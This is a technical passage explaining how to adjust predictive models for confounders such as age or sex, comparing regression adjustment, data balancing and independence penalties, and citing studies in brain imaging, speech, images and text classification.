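The same choice comes up in brain imaging. Researchers often combine scans from several machines and use regression to remove the differences between scanners. They can include characteristics such as age in the regression so that it doesn't remove the effects of those characteristics too. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) argues against including cognitive test scores, because brain structure influences cognition and not the reverse. By the same reasoning, researchers could include a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, because the disease changes the brain.

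Residualising the scans makes sense if brain structure influences the outcome, as in studies of cognition. *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition* regressed confounders out of both the brain measurements and the cognitive scores. It kept 17 variables, including age, sex and head size, and condensed 545 others into components, of which there were 211 in the analyses of the whole dataset. Copying this procedure in a study that detects dementia from scans would be a mistake, because 228 variables would probably predict much of the variation in who has dementia, and residualising would remove that part of the disease's effect from the scans.

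Some researchers fit the regression on healthy people only, a practice that *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) describes as widespread in medical imaging. For diagnosis, this is close to causality-aware adjustment, because everybody in the regression has the same Y and so the coefficient of age contains no effect of the disease. In the linear example, that coefficient would be 0.4. However, the regression ignores what the sick patients' data could show about how age affects the scan, and the analyst may have to extrapolate if few of the healthy people are old.

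### What the adjustment assumes

We need an accurate value of A for every new patient. In the linear example, if the training records contained A plus an independent error with variance 0.25, the regression would give the recorded confounder a coefficient of 0.29 instead of 0.40, so more than a quarter of its effect would stay in the inputs. Age and sex are usually recorded well, but a questionnaire score for depression or alcohol use is much less precise. The effect of an unmeasured confounder stays in the inputs entirely, unless the measured ones happen to capture it.

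The confounder's effect on the inputs also has to be the same in the new population. In *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the case where it differs between hospitals. They use functional MRI to detect autism, depression and ADHD from correlations in activity between brain regions. They regress each correlation on age, sex, head motion and the diagnosis, then subtract only the part of the fit that does not come from the diagnosis. This is causality-aware adjustment, except that they fit a separate regression for each hospital.

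Wang and colleagues proved that one regression shared by all the hospitals leaves a bias in the difference between patients and healthy people. The bias at a hospital is

(effect of the confounder at that hospital − shared estimate) × (difference in the confounder between patients and healthy people)

Suppose a measurement rises by 0.4 per decade of age at one hospital, but the shared estimate is 0.3. If the patients there are on average ten years older than the healthy people, the adjusted data will overstate the effect of the disease by 0.1. The bias disappears if the two groups have the same average age.

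Separate regressions avoid this at the training hospitals, but a new hospital has no regression of its own. Wang and colleagues adjust its data with a weighted average of the training hospitals' coefficients, giving more weight to hospitals whose estimates agree with the others. They acknowledge that some bias remains. On hospitals that supplied no training data, replacing the separate regressions with a shared one lowered accuracy for both the autism and the depression data. The full method classified 64.5% of cases in the depression data correctly, compared with 58.5% for the best competing method, but some of that gain may come from its other components.

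The regression also has to fit the data. Chaibub Neto tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a correctly specified model and 1,000 with a misspecified one, each with two inputs, two confounders and 10,000 training cases. In the correctly specified simulations, all relationships were linear. In the misspecified ones, the inputs depended on the squares of the confounders and the outcome, but the adjustment still assumed linear relationships. Causality-aware adjustment had a lower error than residualisation in every simulation. It was also more accurate in similar experiments with a yes-or-no outcome.

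Beating residualisation does not mean that the adjustment removed the confounding, however. In many of the misspecified datasets, the predictions still varied with the confounder among cases with the same outcome. Chaibub Neto then replaced the straight lines with an additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each variable:

X = f(Y) + g(A) + noise

The adjusted input is X − g(A), where the curve g is estimated on the training data. This adjustment removed the confounding in both versions of the simulation. In the misspecified version, the prediction error was higher than with straight lines, because the straight lines had left some of the confounder in the inputs. This helped the predictions, since the test data came from the same population as the training data. A lower error on such test data can therefore be a sign that the adjustment failed.

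Chaibub Neto simulated additive data for this comparison, which suits the method, and notes that real data may not be additive. Suppose that ageing shrinks the brains of healthy people by 0.4 per unit of age and those of people with the disease by 0.6. The right amount to subtract would then depend on the diagnosis, which is what we are trying to predict, so a more flexible curve for age would not solve the problem.

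### Features from deep networks

Fitting a separate regression for each pixel makes little sense, because the same pixel can show different parts of the body in different patients. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) instead adjusts the values in a neural network's last hidden layer. The analyst trains the network on the images as usual, runs every image through it, and records these values, called features, as the inputs X. The analyst then adjusts each feature for the confounder and trains a logistic regression on the adjusted features.

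The argument for this is that the final step of such a network is a logistic regression on those features, so training gives them a roughly linear relationship to the label, even if the relationship between the pixels and the label is very complicated. The analyst can therefore use a simple linear regression for the adjustment, without retraining the network.

Chaibub Neto tested this by classifying images of handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. In the training data, 98% of the images had a colour that matched their label, green for low digits and red for high ones. Six test sets ranged from the same colouring as the training data to increasingly different ones. Accuracy fell steadily across these sets without adjustment but stayed high with it, although adjustment lowered accuracy when the colouring was the same as in training. Training the network on a colour-balanced dataset helped less than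 adjustment under the larger changes, because the test images' features still contained the colour.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The colour was known exactly and had only two values, so the regression could not get the shape of its effect wrong. The argument about the last layer also applies only to the features' relationship to the label. Training does not force the features to depend linearly on a confounder such as age, or the effects of age and disease to add up. And if a network relied almost entirely on the confounder, its features might contain too little information about the disease for any adjustment to recover.

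*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) explains why residualising a trained network's features or predictions often fails. It assumes that the expected outcome is the sum of a part that depends on the image and a part that depends on the confounder. A network trained only on images learns the image's part plus whatever it can infer about the confounder's part from the image. In the linear example, the model that uses both X and A is 0.627X + 0.161A. The average A for a given X is 0.7X, so a model without A learns 0.627X + 0.161 × 0.7X = 0.74X.

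Residualising these predictions gives 0.74(X − 0.7A). The predictions are uncorrelated with age, but the weight is still 0.74 instead of 0.627. With a single input, this error only changes the scale of the predictions. A network with hundreds of features will have put too much weight on those that reveal age, and subtracting the average effect of age afterwards doesn't change those weights.

Pfeuffer and colleagues propose refitting the network's last layer with the confounder as an extra variable, on patients whose data weren't used to train the rest of the network. They then average the predictions over the distribution of the confounder, so they don't need to know its value for a new patient. In the linear example, this gives the prediction 0.627X. Where age and disease are unrelated, its error is 0.67, hardly better than the unadjusted model's 0.68 and worse than the 0.58 of causality-aware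 adjustment, which uses the new patient's age to correct the scan.

They tested their method by predicting heavy drinking from UK Biobank brain scans. They resampled the training data so that heavy drinking was strongly linked to both sex and age, then tested on data where it was not linked to age. A network trained without the link to age had an AUC of about 0.70, and one trained with it had an AUC of about 0.62. Refitting the last layer recovered most of the difference. Regressing age out of the features recovered only a small part, as did LEACE, a method that erases linear information about a variable from a network's features.

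This supports their criticism of residualisation in deep networks, but it is weaker evidence about diagnosis. The resampling made sex the main signal. Sex affects the brain but is not affected by drinking, so the outcome did not cause the part of the image that predicted it. The comparison also left out causality-aware adjustment.

### When the adjustment leaks the confounder

Regression can also add information about the confounder to the inputs. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can make a model look far more accurate than it is. This happens with flexible models such as decision trees, which predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs.

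Suppose that we want to diagnose ADHD from recordings of speech, with depression as the confounder. One input records whether a person speaks in a monotone (1) or not (0), and the average is 0.30 among people without depression and 0.32 among people with it. Residualisation subtracts the average of the person's group:

| | Monotone | Not monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Without depression | 0.70 | −0.30 |
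| With depression | 0.68 | −0.32 |

Before the adjustment, this input contained almost no information about depression. Now each of its four values reveals whether the person is depressed. A linear model can't make much use of such tiny differences, but a decision tree can separate −0.32 from −0.30 with one split. If people with ADHD are more often depressed, the tree will predict ADHD from depression, which the adjustment was meant to prevent.

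Any input with few distinct values can leak in this way, including ages in whole years and questionnaire scores. Skewed inputs can leak too. For example, an input might be close to 0 for nearly everyone, but a few people with depression might have very high values that raise their group's average to 5. After residualisation, a typical person with depression has a value of about −5 and a typical person without it has a value of about 0.

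Hamdan and colleagues tested residualisation on a real dataset of this kind, with 6,016 speech features from 126 people. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected ADHD with an AUC of 0.71. The AUC rose to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they regressed out only the depression score. They then shuffled each feature among the people before the adjustment, which destroys any real link between speech and ADHD. The AUC should have fallen to 0.5, but it was 0.84, so the model must have been using the depression score.

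They also ran a more extreme test on ten public datasets, using the outcome itself as the confounder. Removing it should have made prediction nearly impossible, but random forests improved on seven datasets, single decision trees on eight and simple neural networks on seven. This test exaggerates the problem, because no real confounder matches the outcome perfectly. With simulated confounders whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, they found signs of leakage in five datasets.

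Hamdan and colleagues did not study causality-aware adjustment, but it seems able to leak too. If it subtracts 0.02 from the monotone input of everyone with depression, the input is 0 or 1 for people without depression and −0.02 or 0.98 for people with it. Chaibub Neto's results are for linear models, which are much less able to exploit this difference.

An improvement after adjustment is therefore a reason to be suspicious, though it can be genuine. For instance, if the correlation between A and Y in the linear example were −0.6 in the training data, the effects of age and disease on the scan would partly cancel out, and causality-aware adjustment would reduce the error from 0.87 with the raw input to 0.58.

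To tell the two apart, Hamdan and colleagues recommend repeating the adjustment with shuffled features, as in the ADHD study. They also recommend training a model on the part of the inputs that the regression removed, which is the values it predicts from the confounders. If this model predicts the outcome better than one trained on the original inputs, the adjustment is probably leaking. In the ADHD data it had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the original inputs. Passing both checks does not rule out leakage, and Hamdan and colleagues know of no test that would.

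## Balancing the training data by matching or weighting

Regression changes the inputs, so it depends on a correct model of how the confounder affects them. The analyst can instead leave the inputs unchanged and match or weight the training cases so that they resemble the balanced population, where the confounder A and the outcome Y are independent. This is attractive for images because it requires no model of how age or sex affects a scan.

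### Three ways to imitate the balanced population

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 30% have a disease. Women make up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so there are 340 women and 660 men. If sex and disease were independent and these totals stayed the same, 30% of each sex would be sick:

| Group | Patients in the records | Patients if sex and disease were independent | Weight |
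|---|---|---|---|
| Sick women | 270 | 102 | 0.38 |
| Sick men | 30 | 198 | 6.6 |
| Healthy women | 70 | 238 | 3.4 |
| Healthy men | 630 | 462 | 0.73 |

The weight is the third column divided by the second. During training, we multiply each patient's contribution to the error by the weight, so one sick man counts as much as 17 sick women.

To derive the weight in general, we write the training distribution and the balanced one side by side:

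training: P(X, Y, A) = P(X|Y, A) P(Y, A)

balanced: P(X|Y, A) P(Y) P(A)

The factor P(X|Y, A) is the same in both, so dividing the lower line by the upper one leaves

weight = P(Y) P(A) / P(Y, A)

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model's weighted average error on the training data is an unbiased estimate of its error in the balanced population.

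Because P(Y, A) = P(Y|A) P(A), the weight also equals P(Y) / P(Y|A). This form is useful when A is continuous or consists of several variables, since the analyst can estimate P(Y|A) with a logistic regression of the disease on the confounders.

Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding patients. To get the proportions in the third column, we would keep all 30 sick men but only 15 sick women, 36 healthy women and 70 healthy men, which is 151 of the 1,000 patients. Matching pairs each sick patient with a healthy one who has the same value of A. Here it would give 70 pairs of women and 30 pairs of men, or 200 patients. Half of these patients are sick, so the model's probabilities would need the Bayes correction for prevalence before use.

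Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that having equal numbers of each class, or of each group, does not make the outcome and the confounder independent. If we kept 300 sick and 300 healthy patients at random, 90% of the sick would still be women.

Weighting keeps every patient but still loses precision, because a few patients have a large influence. The sick men are 3% of the records and receive 20% of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

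(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for these weights is 401, so an average over the 1,000 weighted patients is about as precise as an average over 401 patients from the balanced population. Subsampling leaves only 151 patients.

An analyst who knows the population in which doctors will use the model can match the training data to it instead of balancing the data. Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects a third of a population and is twice as common in men as in women. If sex and disease are more strongly linked among 10,000 training patients than in that population, the analyst can drop or duplicate patients until the four combinations of sex and disease have the right proportions. This makes the same adjustment before training that the Bayes correction for group prevalences makes afterwards. Ploddi and colleagues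 list such weighting among the methods that may need data from the target population, whereas the balanced population can be worked out from the training data alone.

### Overlap and empty groups

The weights exist only if every combination of Y and A that occurs in the balanced population also occurs in the training data, which is called the overlap condition. If the hospital had no records of sick men, the weight for that group would be 0.3 × P(men) / 0. A model could not learn what the disease looks like in men from any weighting of the other patients, because every man in the weighted data would still be healthy.

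The analyst could then collect scans of sick men or restrict the model to women. Causality-aware adjustment would still run on the original data, estimating the effect of sex from the healthy patients and the effect of the disease from the women. But it would have to assume that the disease changes men's scans exactly as it changes women's, and the analyst could not test this assumption with those data. The Covid-19 datasets described earlier had the same problem with age.

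A nearly empty group satisfies the condition but makes the weights extreme. If 99% of the sick patients were women, there would be 3 sick men, each with a weight of about 63, and the effective sample would fall to about 75 patients. What the model learns about the disease in men would depend on those three scans. Adding confounders makes nearly empty groups more likely.

Balancing also changes only the sizes of the groups. If the hospital scanned men only when they were severely ill, its 30 sick men would be unrepresentative of sick men in general, and giving each a weight of 6.6 would increase the effect of this bias.

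### Why balanced training may not be enough

In the linear example, X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + noise, and balancing the training data changes the best prediction of Y using only X from 0.74X to 0.66X. The model trained on balanced data has an error of 1 − 0.5²/0.76 = 0.67 in the balanced population. The table compares it with the unadjusted model and with a model trained on the balanced data with A as a second input.

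| Correlation of A and Y at the new hospital | Unadjusted, X alone | Balanced training, X alone | Balanced training, X and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| −0.6 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Balancing has hardly helped the model that uses X alone. If ρ is the correlation at the new hospital, a prediction bX has the error

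1 + b²(0.76 + 0.4ρ) − 2b(0.5 + 0.4ρ)

The part of the error that depends on ρ is 0.4b(b − 2)ρ, which disappears only if b is 0 or 2. Setting b to 0 ignores the scan, and setting it to 2 gives an error of 2.04, about twice that of guessing the mean. Changing the training data can only change b, and new patients' scans still contain 0.4A, so no choice of training data makes a useful model of this kind stable when ρ changes.

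Adding A as an input solves this, because in the balanced data A is no longer evidence about Y and is useful only for correcting X. The result is the causality-aware model, 0.833(X − 0.4A). Without balancing, the model with the same two inputs did worse than guessing the mean when the correlation reversed.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues derived the same result for linear models with any number of inputs. Even if the model learned from unconfounded data, its expected error depends on the covariance of A and Y at the new site unless the analyst also adjusts the new patients' inputs.

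They then tested matching in a version of their earlier simulations with a yes-or-no outcome and confounder. The predictions were less stable after matching the training data than after causality-aware adjustment of both the training and test inputs.

They also compared five methods on the Parkinson's recordings mentioned earlier, using features that a deep network had learned from the recordings and dividing age into three bands. Each of 100 random splits had 2,933 training cases, 901 test cases with the original link between age and disease, and 900 with the link reversed. Four methods changed only the training data or nothing at all:

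- matching on age
- duplicating cases according to weights from a logistic regression
- causality-aware adjustment of the training inputs alone
- no adjustment

The fifth, causality-aware adjustment of the training and test inputs, was by far the most stable. The unadjusted model's AUC fell the most between the two test sets. On the test set with the original link, every adjustment lowered the AUC, as expected when age is helpful evidence.

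None of the models in this comparison received age as an input, so the experiment does not test the option that worked best in the linear example. It does show that matching alone was a weak remedy on real data. Chaibub Neto and colleagues add that mobile-health researchers often match both the training and the test cases. A matched test set estimates how well a stable model could do, but it cannot show that a model is unstable. In the linear example, the model trained on X alone would have an error of 0.67 on matched test data, and the test would miss the error of 0.88 that occurs when the correlation reverses.

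### When balanced training is enough

Makar and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They prove that the best model in the balanced population has the same error in every population with the same P(Y), whatever the link between A and Y. The model does not need A to make predictions for new patients.

The proof assumes that some part of the input, called X\*, is unaffected by A and contains all the information the input carries about Y. It also assumes that X\* can be recovered exactly from X. The main example is photographs of water birds and land birds, in which the background (water or land) is the confounder. The bird is X\*, since the species affects the picture only through the bird.

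The proof first shows that the best model in the balanced population uses only X\*. Once X\* is known, the rest of the picture adds no information about the species, because it depends on the background, which is unrelated to the species in that population. Then, because A does not affect X\*, the relationship between X\* and Y is the same in every population with the same P(Y), so the model's error is also the same.

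The linear example breaks the assumption because X is a single number that mixes the disease, age and noise, so every function of it except a constant depends on age. The assumption fails less obviously in the five-input simulations, where a weighted sum of the inputs can cancel the effects of A but usually loses some information about Y. The model with the lowest error in the balanced population therefore still depends partly on A.

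Adding A as an input makes the assumption true, because X − 0.4A can then be calculated exactly and contains all the information about Y. The assumption would also hold if the scan had a second feature that recorded age perfectly. Suppose instead that this feature, W, equals A plus an independent error with variance 0.25. The best model in the balanced population is then 0.79X − 0.25W, and its error is 0.56 when the correlation is 0.6 and 0.65 when it is −0.6. The error still varies, but much less than without W, when it ranges from 0.46 to 0.88.

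A model that does not receive the confounder can subtract its effect only if it can infer the confounder from the inputs. Brain scans may allow this if they show age in regions that the disease does not affect, but a few summary measurements from an accelerometer may not.

Schrouff and colleagues tested the assumption on images built to meet it or break it. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was low or high, and the confounder was a strip of coloured noise along the top of the image. A model trained on data with a strong link between colour and digit classified 94% of images correctly on similar data, 72% on data with no link, and 38% in the worst of the four combinations of colour and digit. Training on balanced data raised accuracy to 88% on data with no link and 84% in the worst combination.

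In a further test, the colour depended on the digit and the confounder together, so that one colour appeared only with one class of digit even after balancing. The model was 90% accurate on its own balanced data. On images whose colour no longer depended on the digit, its accuracy was 67% overall and zero in the worst combination. This test is harder than one that changes only the link between A and Y, because P(X|Y, A) also changed, and balancing is not meant to correct that.

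Another version added a confounder that the researchers did not balance, a green cross whose position was linked to the digit. Accuracy in the worst combination was 56%. Similarly, balancing on sex does not correct for an unrecorded difference between scanners.

In a more realistic case, the task was to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Half the women and about 7% of the men had blond hair. Balancing the training data raised accuracy in the worst group from 31% to 67%, and starting from a network pretrained on a large image collection raised it to 73%. Overall accuracy was 87%, and Schrouff and colleagues think the remaining gap is probably due to another confounder.

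Balancing can work less well in a causal task, where Y is a common effect of the useful part of the input and of whatever links Y to A. Balancing selects on Y and A together, which creates an association between the useful part and A that did not exist before. The best model for the balanced data is therefore generally not the best one available. Schrouff and colleagues tested this by predicting whether readers found a product review helpful. A model trained on jointly balanced data got 57% right, compared with 66% for a model trained on data balanced only by class. But the 66% came from data where that model's shortcut still worked. On data where the shortcut was useless, the jointly balanced model was slightly ahead, with 58% against 56%, so the theory is stronger evidence than these numbers that joint balancing can hurt performance in causal tasks.

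### Weighting and subsampling in large networks

Weighting and subsampling aim at the same balanced population, but they can behave very differently in a large neural network, because the network may fit every training case perfectly. If it has memorised the 30 sick men, their errors are close to zero, and multiplying those errors by 6.6 changes almost nothing. Subsampling still has an effect because it removes cases that would otherwise influence the model.

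*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a small 2025 project on the CIFAR-10 images, reports that weights affected predictions only slightly, and mainly early in training. The effect was clearer when training penalised large parameters (L2 regularisation), but not when it used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. A summary of earlier experiments in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that subsampling the majority group lowered the error on minority groups in very large models, while giving the minority more weight did not. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a small balanced dataset made it more robust than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one.

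Subsampling 1,000 patients down to 151 would leave far too few to train a network from scratch. Last-layer retraining avoids this by training the whole network on the full training set, then replacing its final layer with one fitted on a held-out set, which can be balanced.

Some researchers had found that retraining a network's last layer on held-out data improved accuracy on the worst group even when the held-out set was no more balanced than the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using two image and two text benchmarks. Retraining helped greatly when the groups were better balanced in the held-out set than in training, but did not help when their proportions were the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the new layer benefits from features the network had not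 already fitted. Methods that seemed to work without group labels had been balancing the groups indirectly. An analyst therefore needs to record the confounder only for the held-out cases, and can add it as an input to the new layer if it will be available for new patients.

Weights can work in the last layer, because it has far fewer parameters than the whole network and often cannot fit every case. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that they then have to be stronger than the usual formula suggests. Let π be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining cases. The weight on the rarer class that makes the two classes' errors equal is

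(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

With 100 features, 500 cases and a rarer class of 20%, the usual weight on the rarer class is 4 and the corrected one is 7. If the averages of the two classes are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error of 5.5% with the corrected weight and 9.1% with subsampling, which would leave only 200 cases for the same 100 features. If the ratio of features to cases (δ) is more than twice the rarer class's share of the cases (π), no weight can equalise the errors of the two classes.

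These results assume normally distributed features and a squared-error loss, although experiments on photographs also tended to need a larger weight when there were fewer cases. They also concern two classes, not the four combinations of disease and confounder, and the formula minimises the error of the worse class instead of the average error in the balanced population. Applying it directly to the weights for sick men and healthy women would be a guess. Still, weights seem preferable to subsampling when a small final layer has few cases to learn from, and subsampling seems preferable when the model can fit all the training data.

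Analysts who cannot balance on every variable also have to choose which ones to balance. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two large radiology models on datasets with different mixes of patients. Balancing by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised the average accuracy within groups by two to three percentage points. They could predict which variables would help by measuring how far apart groups with the same diagnosis lay in the pre-trained model's features.

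This suggests checking the imaging variables before the demographic ones. But Alloula and colleagues varied the number of patients in each group, not how strongly group was linked to diagnosis. Their results therefore don't show that such a link is harmless, and a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still have 90% of its disease in women.

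## Training predictions to be independent of the confounder

Regression can't correct single pixels or words for a confounder, so for images and text researchers often change what the model learns to minimise. An ordinary network minimises its average prediction error. Here the analyst adds a penalty that grows as the predictions depend more on the confounder A:

training objective = average prediction error + λ × dependence of the predictions on A

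The number λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up to reduce the predictions' dependence on A. If λ is 0, the network trains as usual. If it is very large, the network learns to give every case the same prediction, which does not depend on A. The training data must include A, but doctors can use the trained model on patients whose A was not recorded.

The analyst must choose how to measure dependence and which kind of independence to require. The right kind depends on the causal direction, and a penalty that enforces the wrong kind can make a model worse than no penalty.

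### The maximum mean discrepancy

Suppose A is sex, and we want to know whether a model's scores differ between women and men. Comparing the average scores is not enough, because two groups can have the same average and very different scores. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions. For two distributions P and Q, it is

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value, over all ω in Ω, of (average of ω under P − average of ω under Q)

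Here ω is a function that turns each score into a number, and Ω is a family of such functions. If Ω contained only the function that leaves the score unchanged, the MMD would be the difference between the two groups' average scores. Researchers normally use a large family of smooth functions of limited size. The MMD is then 0 only if the two distributions are identical, because otherwise at least one function would have a different average in each group.

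We don't have to search through the functions one by one. For the usual families, the squared MMD depends only on how similar the scores are within and between the groups:

MMD² = average similarity among women + average similarity among men − 2 × average similarity between women and men

A common measure of the similarity of two scores s and t is exp(−(s − t)²/2), which is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose two women have scores of 0 and 2, and two men both have a score of 1. Both groups have an average score of 1, but the average similarity is 0.568 among the women (counting each score's similarity to itself), 1 among the men and 0.607 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355. If the men's scores were also 0 and 2, MMD² would be 0.

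Networks train on small random batches of cases, so the software estimates the MMD in each batch and adjusts the network to reduce it.

### Which independence to require

There are two natural requirements. Marginal independence means that the predictions are independent of A overall, so the scores of women and men have the same distribution. Separation means that the predictions are independent of A among cases with the same outcome, so the scores of sick women and sick men have the same distribution, and so do those of healthy women and healthy men. Each has its own penalty:

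marginal penalty = MMD between the scores of women and men

conditional penalty = MMD between sick women and sick men + MMD between healthy women and healthy men

Veitch and colleagues start from a third property, counterfactual invariance. Let X(a) be the input we would have seen for a case if A had been a and nothing else had changed. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for every case and every pair of values a and a′. For film reviews, this means the predicted rating would have been the same if the film had belonged to another genre.

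We cannot check counterfactual invariance directly because we never observe the same case with two different values of A. But a counterfactually invariant model can use only the part of the input that A does not affect, and the causal graph shows how that part relates to A in ordinary data.

In an anticausal task, the outcome Y causes the unaffected part. Any open path from that part to A goes through Y and then through a common cause or selection. Comparing cases with the same Y blocks all these paths, so the model must satisfy separation.

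In a causal task with a common cause, the path is

unaffected part → Y ← common cause → A

Y is a collider here, so the path through Y is already blocked, and the model's predictions must be marginally independent of the confounder. Comparing cases with the same Y would open the path.

In a causal task with selection, the path is

unaffected part → Y → selection ← A

Including only selected cases in the dataset opens the path, and comparing cases with the same Y blocks it again. The model must therefore satisfy separation, provided that A does not influence Y through the rest of the input. Veitch and colleagues call the link between A and Y "purely spurious" when the rest of the input adds no information about Y once we know A and the part of the input that A does not affect.

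| Causal direction | Source of the link between A and Y | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes X | Common cause, selection or both | Separation |
| X causes Y | Common cause only | Marginal independence |
| X causes Y | Selection only, and the link is purely spurious | Separation |

The theorem does not give a requirement for a causal task with both a common cause and selection.

Marginal independence is the wrong condition for diagnosis because a perfect diagnosis can violate it. Suppose a clinic sees 100 women and 100 men, and 60 of the women and 20 of the men have a disease. A perfect diagnosis flags those 60 women and 20 men, which breaks marginal independence because it flags three times as many women as men. It still satisfies separation, because it flags every sick person and no healthy person of either sex.

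A model that satisfied marginal independence would have to flag the same number of women and men. If it flagged 40 of each, it would miss at least 20 sick women and wrongly flag at least 20 healthy men. Flagging any other equal number would also produce at least 40 errors among the 200 patients.

An imperfect model has the same problem. If it flags a share t of sick patients and f of healthy ones, regardless of sex, it flags tπ + f(1 − π) of a group with prevalence π. It flags two groups with different prevalences at the same rate only if t = f, in which case its output is independent of the disease.

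The two regression adjustments described earlier correspond to these two requirements. In the linear example, residualisation leaves 0.5Y − 0.3A + noise, whose covariance with A is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0. If the variables are normally distributed, the adjusted input is therefore independent of A overall. Causality-aware adjustment leaves 0.5Y + noise, which is independent of A among cases with the same Y.

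A penalty can't reproduce the second result in the linear example if the model receives only X. As with balanced training, a model that isn't given A can remove A's effect only if A can be inferred from the input, as may be possible with a whole image.

### Why separation keeps the error constant

The counterfactual argument is hard to apply to a trait such as sex or race, because it is unclear what else about the person would change if the trait were different. In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) give a reason for requiring separation that does not need counterfactuals. They prove that a model satisfying separation has the same average error however strongly A and Y are linked where it is used, as long as P(X|Y, A) and the prevalence P(Y) stay the same.

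The proof is short. Let R(y, a) be the model's average error among cases with Y = y and A = a. It depends only on the model and on P(X|Y, A), so it is the same at every hospital. With two values of A, the overall error is

R = Σ P(Y = y) [P(A = 0|Y = y) R(y, 0) + P(A = 1|Y = y) R(y, 1)]

where the sum runs over the values of Y. Under separation, the model's scores have the same distribution in both groups with the same Y, so R(y, 0) = R(y, 1). Call this common value R(y). The two probabilities in the square brackets add up to 1, which leaves

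R = Σ P(Y = y) R(y)

The link between A and Y no longer appears.

Suppose a model misses 5% of sick women and 50% of sick men. It misses 9.5% of sick patients at a hospital where 90% of them are women, and 45.5% at a hospital where 10% are. A model that missed 20% of each group would miss 20% at both hospitals.

If the error stays constant for every possible link, sick women and sick men must have the same average error, but their scores could still have different distributions, so separation may not hold. Makar and D'Amour also prove that, among the models with constant error, the best one satisfies separation. This proof relies on the earlier assumption that the model can recover a part of the input that A does not affect and that contains all the information about Y.

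Separation therefore usually lowers accuracy on patients like those in the training data. Marginal independence lowers it more. Makar and D'Amour show that marginal independence conflicts with the best constant-error model whenever A and Y are linked in the population where doctors use the model.

Requiring invariance can also discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an input that is 1 only when both Y and A are 1, like a sign that appears only in women with the disease. Anyone with the sign is sick, whatever the population, so a model should use it. But a counterfactually invariant model can't, since the sign would be absent if the same patient were a man. Such a model can only give everyone in this example the same probability. They prove that the best invariant model has the lowest worst-case error if the link between A and Y is purely spurious and the data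 contain more than one outcome for each value of A. An analyst who knows of a sign like this should consider what the penalty will remove before imposing it.

### The connection to fairness

Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination also use separation and marginal independence as standard definitions of fairness, and call them equalised odds and demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness, a third definition, requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group, such as another race. Except in unusual cases, a model cannot satisfy all the main definitions of group fairness at once, so people have to choose between them.

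Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that this choice can depend on how the data arose. They assume that the link between group and outcome is purely spurious, and work through three cases:

- **Measurement error.** Race affects which crimes the police record but not who commits them. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
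- **Selection on the outcome.** Sick people and richer people are more likely to have a laboratory test, so they are overrepresented in the records. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equalised odds.
- **Selection on the inputs.** A bank has repayment records only for people who chose it, and their finances and group both influenced that choice. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to calibration across groups, meaning that people with the same prediction repay at the same rate in every group.

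Diagnosis from a hospital's selected records is like the laboratory case. However, Anthis and Veitch do not resolve what the counterfactual means. They imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask whether a white Bob would have had white parents or grandparents, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Makar and D'Amour's argument does not depend on the answer, because it concerns only error rates in populations with different mixes of patients.

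### Experiments with text

Veitch and colleagues tested the two penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on text where they could control the confounder. In the first experiment, BERT had to predict whether an Amazon clothing review gave at least four stars. They tossed a coin for each review to decide whether to add the suffix "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to common words such as "the". They then selected reviews so that the suffix was linked to the rating.

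The suffix has no meaning, so swapping it should not change a good model's prediction. With the conditional penalty, which matches the anticausal direction, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could make the predictions steadier, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

Their second experiment used natural confounding. A was the sentiment of a review, positive or negative, with the star rating as a proxy. In the anticausal version, the model predicted whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, which affects what people write. In the causal version, it predicted whether readers had voted the review helpful. They changed the sentiment of reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives.

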